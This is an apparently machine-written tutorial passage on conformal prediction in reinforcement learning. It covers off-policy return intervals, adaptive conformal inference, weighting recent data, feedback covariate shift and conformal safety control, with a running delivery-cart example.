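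All 50 intervals have the same centre, so with ξ = 0.8 the combined interval is the tenth widest. Its width is the same at every state, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Gan and colleagues note that one could use the CQR score instead.

### What the theorem guarantees

Gan and colleagues prove that, as the amount of calibration data grows without limit, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ − w| − √(2Lγᵏ · W).

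The middle term is half the average error in the weights, where w is the true weight and ŵ the estimate, both scaled to average 1. If the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, this term allows coverage to fall by 10 percentage points. In the last term, L is an upper limit on the probability density of the return, and W is the expected Wasserstein distance between the learned and true return distributions at the worst state. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

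The proof compares the real test point with two artificial ones.

1. Draw a new segment from the buffer in the same way as the calibration segments. Given the buffer's contents, its score is exchangeable with theirs, so the interval covers its pseudo-return with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Replace it with a fresh starting state and a pseudo-return from the same model. With unlimited data, the buffer matches the distribution it came from, and only the error in the weights remains.
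3. Replace the pseudo-return with the true return. The two differ only after k steps, which shrinks the Wasserstein distance by a factor of γᵏ. The square root comes from converting a distance in points into a difference in probability.

We can put numbers into the last term to see how much the theorem guarantees. We assume a 90% target, γ = 0.8, a density limit of 0.4, a model error of 0.5 points and perfect weights.

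| Observed steps k | Last term | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 69% |
| 23 | 0.05 | 85% |

Halving both the density limit and the model error would only halve these losses. With γ = 0.99, bringing the last term down to 0.05 would take about 500 observed steps instead of 23. The theorem therefore can't explain good coverage with k between 1 and 5, the range Gan and colleagues mainly tested.

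### How it did in simulations

Gan and colleagues used 400 trajectories of 30 steps, with γ = 0.8, for a test problem with two states, whose average rewards were 2 and 1. For another problem, which had a continuous state with two coordinates, they used 200 trajectories of 30 steps and estimated the quantiles with a neural network. In both, they predicted returns for the behaviour policy and for a slightly different target policy. Over 50 repetitions, coverage was close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, which was not true of the uncorrected quantile intervals. The table gives results for the two-state problem without a change of policy, with ξ = 0.8.

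| Observed steps k | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.56 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.50 |

Gan and colleagues recommend k = 2 or 3. They treat the higher coverage at larger k as a drawback and attribute it to harder weight estimation and more dependence between the samples. The rule for combining intervals may be a simpler explanation. With ξ = 0.8, each single interval has a target coverage of 92%, and taking one of the wider ones adds about another point. If the scores were accurate, the procedure would cover about 93% of returns, which is close to its coverage at large k. The 90% at k = 2 would then result from two errors that roughly cancel: a model tail that is too narrow or off-centre, and a combination rule that is too conservative.

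Gan and colleagues chose ξ by comparing intervals with nearly exact returns, which they obtained by simulating much longer trajectories. For k = 2 without a change of policy, coverage fell from 95% to 90% as ξ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and the average interval length fell from 10.2 to 8.2. Someone with only a log of short trajectories could not tune ξ this way, and anyone who could observe nearly exact returns could calibrate on them directly.

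The two-state problem has an easier solution when the policy doesn't change. After 30 steps with γ = 0.8, later rewards have only 0.1% of their original weight, so the discounted sum over a whole trajectory is almost exactly the return from its first state. A few hundred trajectories would therefore give a few hundred independent scores, without weights or a model tail. The method of Gan and colleagues is more useful when γ is close to 1 or the target policy is different. But with γ = 0.99, the model's tail still has 95% of its original weight after five steps, so nearly all of the calibration depends on the model.

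They did test γ = 0.99 in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Coverage was again near 90%, though it varied more between repetitions. Intervals taken directly from the estimated return distribution had worse coverage. The two policies were similar, since both acted mostly at random and took trained actions only 30% and 20% of the time. The return distribution was also estimated from complete simulated runs instead of bootstrapped targets, so the test avoided bootstrapping error, which is the most worrying kind for a learning agent. The theorem doesn't apply to this test because the car loses exactly one point per step, so its return has no probability density.

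Gan and colleagues also compared their method with that of Foffano and colleagues on the two-state problem, with a horizon of 20 steps and a change of policy. Gan's method had better coverage and shorter intervals. However, Gan and colleagues fitted the weights for Foffano's method with a linear regression, and another choice might have narrowed the difference.

### What random draws add when episodes are few

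The random draws apply the weights and so correct the mix of states and actions, but they don't make up for having too few independent trajectories. Correlation disappears only in the second step of the proof, where the number of trajectories goes to infinity.

In the earlier buffer, each of the 10 episodes has a single score throughout. If the overall target is 95% and ξ = 0.5, each of the 50 intervals has a target of 97.5%. A draw of 200 segments contains about 20 from the worst episode, so q is almost always that episode's score. All 50 intervals are then identical, which makes the result look stable, but they depend on the same 10 scores and coverage is still only 91%.

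If we treated each episode as one data point, weighted conformal prediction would produce an infinite interval in this situation because of the new episode's weight, and that would serve as a warning. Gan and colleagues leave that weight out because it depends on future actions, so their intervals are always finite. Their simulations use 200 or 400 trajectories, so they don't test how the method performs with ten.

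How they split the data may also matter. Their algorithm assigns single transitions to training or calibration, so a calibration segment can have neighbours from the same trajectory in the training set. Assigning whole trajectories to one set or the other avoids this, and their main proof assumes this kind of split.

An agent with few trajectories under the target policy can instead take one segment from the start of each calibration trajectory, with k as large as the record allows. The scores are then independent and need no weights. The rank argument gives exact coverage of the pseudo-return, so the only remaining error is in the model's tail.

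## How can calibration keep up while the policy changes?

An interval calibrated for a frozen policy loses its guarantee when the agent starts learning again. The guarantee can also fail when the agent uses the intervals to choose its actions. Suppose the cart's agent accepts an extra delivery round whenever the lower end of its interval is above 30 points, but it calibrated the intervals on shifts without extra rounds. The extra rounds drain the battery and make the totals less predictable, so the intervals contain too few of them. If the agent recalibrates on these shifts, its intervals widen, more of the lower ends drop below 30, and it accepts fewer rounds, so the new calibration set no longer matches its behavior.

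### Adjusting the miss level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction that needs no model of how the data change. It replaces the permitted miss rate α with a working level αₜ, which the agent updates after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel when one interval in ten misses.

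If the working level drops below 0, the interval is the whole number line and can't miss, so the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Each update changes the level by at most η, so the level stays between −η and 1 + η.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the level moves by η times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Dividing by ηT gives

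average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (ηT).

With η = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, the numerator is at most 0.91 in absolute value, so the average miss rate is within 0.091 of α after 1,000 steps and within 0.0091 after 10,000.

The bound is tighter for too many misses than for too few. The level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.01, so the first 1,000 steps can have at most 111 misses, 11 above the target of 100. The level can rise from 0.1 to 1.01, so there could be as few as 9 misses.

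This derivation uses only arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the agent changes its policy in response to the intervals. The method therefore suits reinforcement learning.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method with η = 0.005 and a 90% target on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected if misses were independent. They also applied CQR to county vote totals from the 2020 US election, ordered by time zone. Coverage dropped sharply with a fixed level when the time zone changed, but stayed near 90% with the adaptive one.

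### What a correct average leaves open

Average coverage can be right even if the intervals are useless. Suppose a new policy produces totals so unusual that every finite interval misses them. Starting from 0.1, the working level falls below 0 after 12 misses in a row. The agent then outputs the whole number line until the level is back at 0. From there it repeats a cycle of one finite interval, which misses, followed by the whole number line nine times. Coverage converges to 90%, although no finite interval ever contains a total. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

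A larger step size adapts faster but makes the widths less stable. With η = 0.05, three misses in a row can take the level from 0.1 to −0.035, which makes the next seven intervals infinite.

To bound coverage at a single step, Gibbs and Candès assume that the data depend on a randomly changing hidden state, that the process has settled into its long-run behaviour, and that the calibration set stays fixed. The best step size η in their bound is √(2d), where d is the average change per step in the working level that would give exact coverage. If d is 0.0001, η is about 0.014, and even with ideal scores the bound allows the miss rate to differ from its target by about 12 percentage points (root mean square). They also assume that the intervals don't affect the hidden state, but the intervals do affect the state of the cart's battery.

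The update also needs each outcome before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. Suppose the cart's agent predicts a return at every step and sees each outcome 459 steps late, the waiting time in the earlier example with γ = 0.99. If every finite interval misses, the run of 12 misses becomes a run of 471. After the agent processes them all, the level is about −4.1, and bringing it back to 0 takes more than 4,000 hits with infinite intervals. Bootstrapped targets arrive sooner, but the guarantee would then apply to the targets instead of the returns. Predicting only once per shift avoids the delay, but at one shift a day, 1,000 updates take almost three years.

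### Giving recent data more weight

The agent can also reduce the influence of old data before any interval misses. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration score a weight chosen in advance, such as ρᵏ for a score that is k steps old, with ρ slightly below 1. The new score has weight 1, and Q is the weighted quantile. Unlike the weights for a known change of policy, these are only a guess about which data are still relevant, so some coverage may be lost.

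The bound on this loss uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let dᵢ be this distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with the new score and score i swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

To prove this, we pick one score from the list at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. At most a share α of the total weight lies above the weighted quantile, so the picked score exceeds it with probability at most α. Swapping the new score with the picked one changes this probability by at most the corresponding distance, and averaging over the random pick gives the bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the same result for data with any joint distribution, as long as no old score has more weight than the new one.

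If the data are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. For the cart, this bound is 37 points 100 shifts after a major policy change and falls below 5 points after about 300 shifts. With 1,000 equally weighted scores, the bound after 300 shifts would be 70 points.

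Forgetting old scores faster leaves fewer to calibrate on. With ρ = 0.99 and a long record, the new score has about 1% of the total weight. With ρ = 0.9 it has at least 10%, so a 90% interval is always infinite.

Barber and colleagues tested ρ = 0.99 with a 90% target on two simulated series and on Australian electricity data. In one version they also gave recent data more weight when fitting the model.

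| Method | Abrupt changes: coverage | Width | Gradual drift: coverage | Width | Electricity: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 83.8% | 3.73 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Weighted scores | 88.4% | 6.83 | 88.8% | 4.29 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Weighted scores and weighted fit | 90.6% | 4.13 | 90.7% | 3.45 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the scores restored most of the coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the fit as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones, because the model described the current data better. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity data, equal weights gave 89.9% coverage, so the earlier shortfall came from the order of the data.

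The agent can't calculate the bound because it doesn't know the distances. It also can't try several values of ρ and keep the one that worked best on the data, because the simple bound requires weights that don't depend on the data. Barber and colleagues point out that if the new data look nothing like the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### When the agent knows how it changed the data

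The probabilities with which an agent chose its actions are often known. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), by Fannjiang and colleagues, shows how to use them. In feedback covariate shift, the choice of new inputs depends on earlier data, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a laboratory may use a model trained on earlier tests to choose the next protein to test, but this choice doesn't change how a given protein behaves. The paper gives a valid interval for one round of such choices with any regression model.

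*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to many rounds. The method weights each data point by the probability that it came last, given the set of points but not their order.

Suppose the cart's agent picks its first route with equal probabilities. After a slow trip on the short route, it switches to the long one with probability 0.9. After a fast trip on the long route, it switches to the short one with probability 0.1. If it made one slow trip on the short route and one fast trip on the long route, the probability of its actions is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the long route came last and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the short route came last. Normalizing these gives the long-route trip a weight of 0.9 and the short-route trip a weight of 0.1. The probabilities of the travel times are the same in both orders and cancel,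 so they aren't needed to compute the weights.

Nineteen calibration points and a new one can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. For each order, the agent would also need the action probabilities it would have had after learning from the data in that order. Prinster and colleagues make the calculation feasible for particular kinds of feedback by cancelling the factors that don't depend on the order. In simulated protein design and active learning, where a model chooses its own training examples, their intervals maintained coverage when existing methods did not.

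The resulting guarantee applies at the time of each prediction, whereas adaptive conformal inference gives a guarantee only over the long run. However, the per-prediction guarantee requires a fixed relation between input and outcome. This assumption is reasonable for the travel time on a chosen route, but it fails for a return that also depends on later actions if the policy that chooses those actions keeps changing.

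### Acting on the error of a forecast

Several control methods avoid this difficulty by covering a quantity that the agent observes soon after predicting it. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a network to forecast how close a simulated car would be to the nearest other vehicle three steps later. They cover the forecast's error with a margin q, which rises by η(1 − α) when the error exceeds it and falls by ηα otherwise. When the forecast closeness plus q passes a threshold, the car switches from a fast driving policy to a cautious one.

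If errors never exceed B, the miss rate over any W steps is at most α + (B + η)/(ηW). Huang and colleagues set η to a tenth of the estimated B, so over 100 steps the miss rate could exceed its target by up to 11 percentage points. For a guarantee about the policy, they also assume that it is "eventually safe", meaning that keeping q high for long enough brings the miss rate below the target. Slowing down could lower the miss rate by making the traffic easier to predict. These guarantees don't bound the probability of a collision.

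They trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then raised the speed limit. An episode ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision.

| Policy | Limit 30: duration | Speed | Limit 40: duration | Speed | Limit 50: duration | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s | 29.0 | 19.4 s | 35.1 | 13.3 s | 36.0 |
| Trained with q as an input | 32.2 s | 29.4 | 25.0 s | 32.1 | 20.1 s | 34.0 |
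| Switching on q | 38.7 s | 24.2 | 37.8 s | 23.9 | 34.9 s | 25.3 |

The switching policy crashed less but drove much more slowly. In a fairer comparison that varied the threshold, it drove faster than the alternatives, including switching on the forecast alone, at the same level of safety. The agent that received q as an input made less use of it. Huang and colleagues suspect that q was always small in training, so the agent never learned what to do when q was large.

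Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use a similar margin to restrict each action. They describe safety with a function h that is positive in safe states, and require that h shrink by no more than a set fraction per step. A learned model predicts whether an action meets this condition. The conformal quantile is calibrated to cover the error in the predicted safety margin. The controller subtracts this quantile from the predicted margin and allows only actions for which the result is nonnegative.

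In simulation, a mobile robot avoided an obstacle with the conformal correction but hit it without. Over ten learning runs of 50 episodes each, h stayed positive for both the robot and a pendulum, with three different models of the dynamics.

They state in their theorem that the condition holds with probability 1 − α at each step, but the adaptive method guarantees only an average over time. In the long run, violations make up at most about a fraction α of steps, provided that the controller always finds an allowed action. It can fail to find one, because an infinite margin rules out every action.

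### Verifying a policy before using it

Another option is to let the policy change during training and recalibrate once it is fixed. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* does this for the error in predicted states over a whole trajectory. It trains a policy together with a model of the environment, then uses new trajectories to find how far the true states may lie from the predicted ones, which gives a region around each predicted state. If none of the regions along a predicted trajectory contains an unsafe state, the method counts the trajectory's starting state as verified.

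The experiments used 1,000 trajectories for calibration and 2,000 starting states for verification. With α = 0.1 and an error probability of δ = 0.05 for the verification sample, the lower bound on the probability of a safe trajectory is

(verified share − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95.

Even if the method verifies every starting state, the bound is only 83%. In a pole-balancing task, the trained policy had a high safety bound for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful bound beyond 20 steps.

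The theorem assumes independent starting states and a coverage guarantee at every fixed starting state, but ordinary conformal calibration provides coverage only on average over starting states. Average coverage is enough if the bound subtracts α from the probability that the regions are safe, instead of multiplying that probability by 1 − α. The resulting bound is hardly lower when the regions are safe for nearly all starting states.

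### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use calibration to choose the policy itself. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π that may be dangerous. The combined policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

min(π, β · π₀).

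A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the optimised one. The guarantee covers the expected loss from the next action, such as the probability of dropping a parcel.

Suppose the cart can drive at three speeds, and the permitted drop rate is 10%.

| Speed | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Combined, β = 2 | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% | 60% | 5% |
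| Fast | 5% | 60% | 20% | 30% |

The agent has no access to the true drop rates, only a log of 2,000 trips under the safe policy. It weights each trip by the ratio of the combined policy's probability to the safe policy's, which is 4 for fast trips and 0.29 for slow ones. It also adds an imaginary trip with a dropped parcel and the largest weight, to allow for the unknown next trip. If the log matches the true rates, the estimated drop rate is 9.4% for β = 2 and 10.4% for β = 2.5.

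The agent tests values of β in increasing order and stops before the first one whose risk exceeds the limit. If it instead tested them all and kept the largest that looked safe, it would favour values whose risk it happened to underestimate from the log. To act, the agent can draw a speed from the optimised policy and sometimes reject it, so neither policy needs retraining. With β = 2, it accepts all slower draws and one in six fast ones, and draws again after each rejection.

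The expected loss is then at most α + max(α, B − α) · ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the expected relative change in the selected β when a different calibration point is left out. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, this allows a drop rate of up to 14.5%. The theorem also requires exact weights and policies that give positive probability to the same actions. Computing the exact weights again involves every possible order of the data. In practice, Prinster and colleagues replace the past policies with a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, but the theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

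The guarantee holds on average over situations, and their distribution must stay the same. The starting states of shifts may meet this condition, but the states within a shift depend on the cart's earlier actions. Treating a whole shift as one action would bring back the product of probability ratios that makes long episodes hard to reweight.

In an active learning test on three data sets, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at its 20% limit while the model's test error fell. Another test used a small language model to design sequences, as a stand-in for protein design. Without control, more than 80% of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. Limiting that share to somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.
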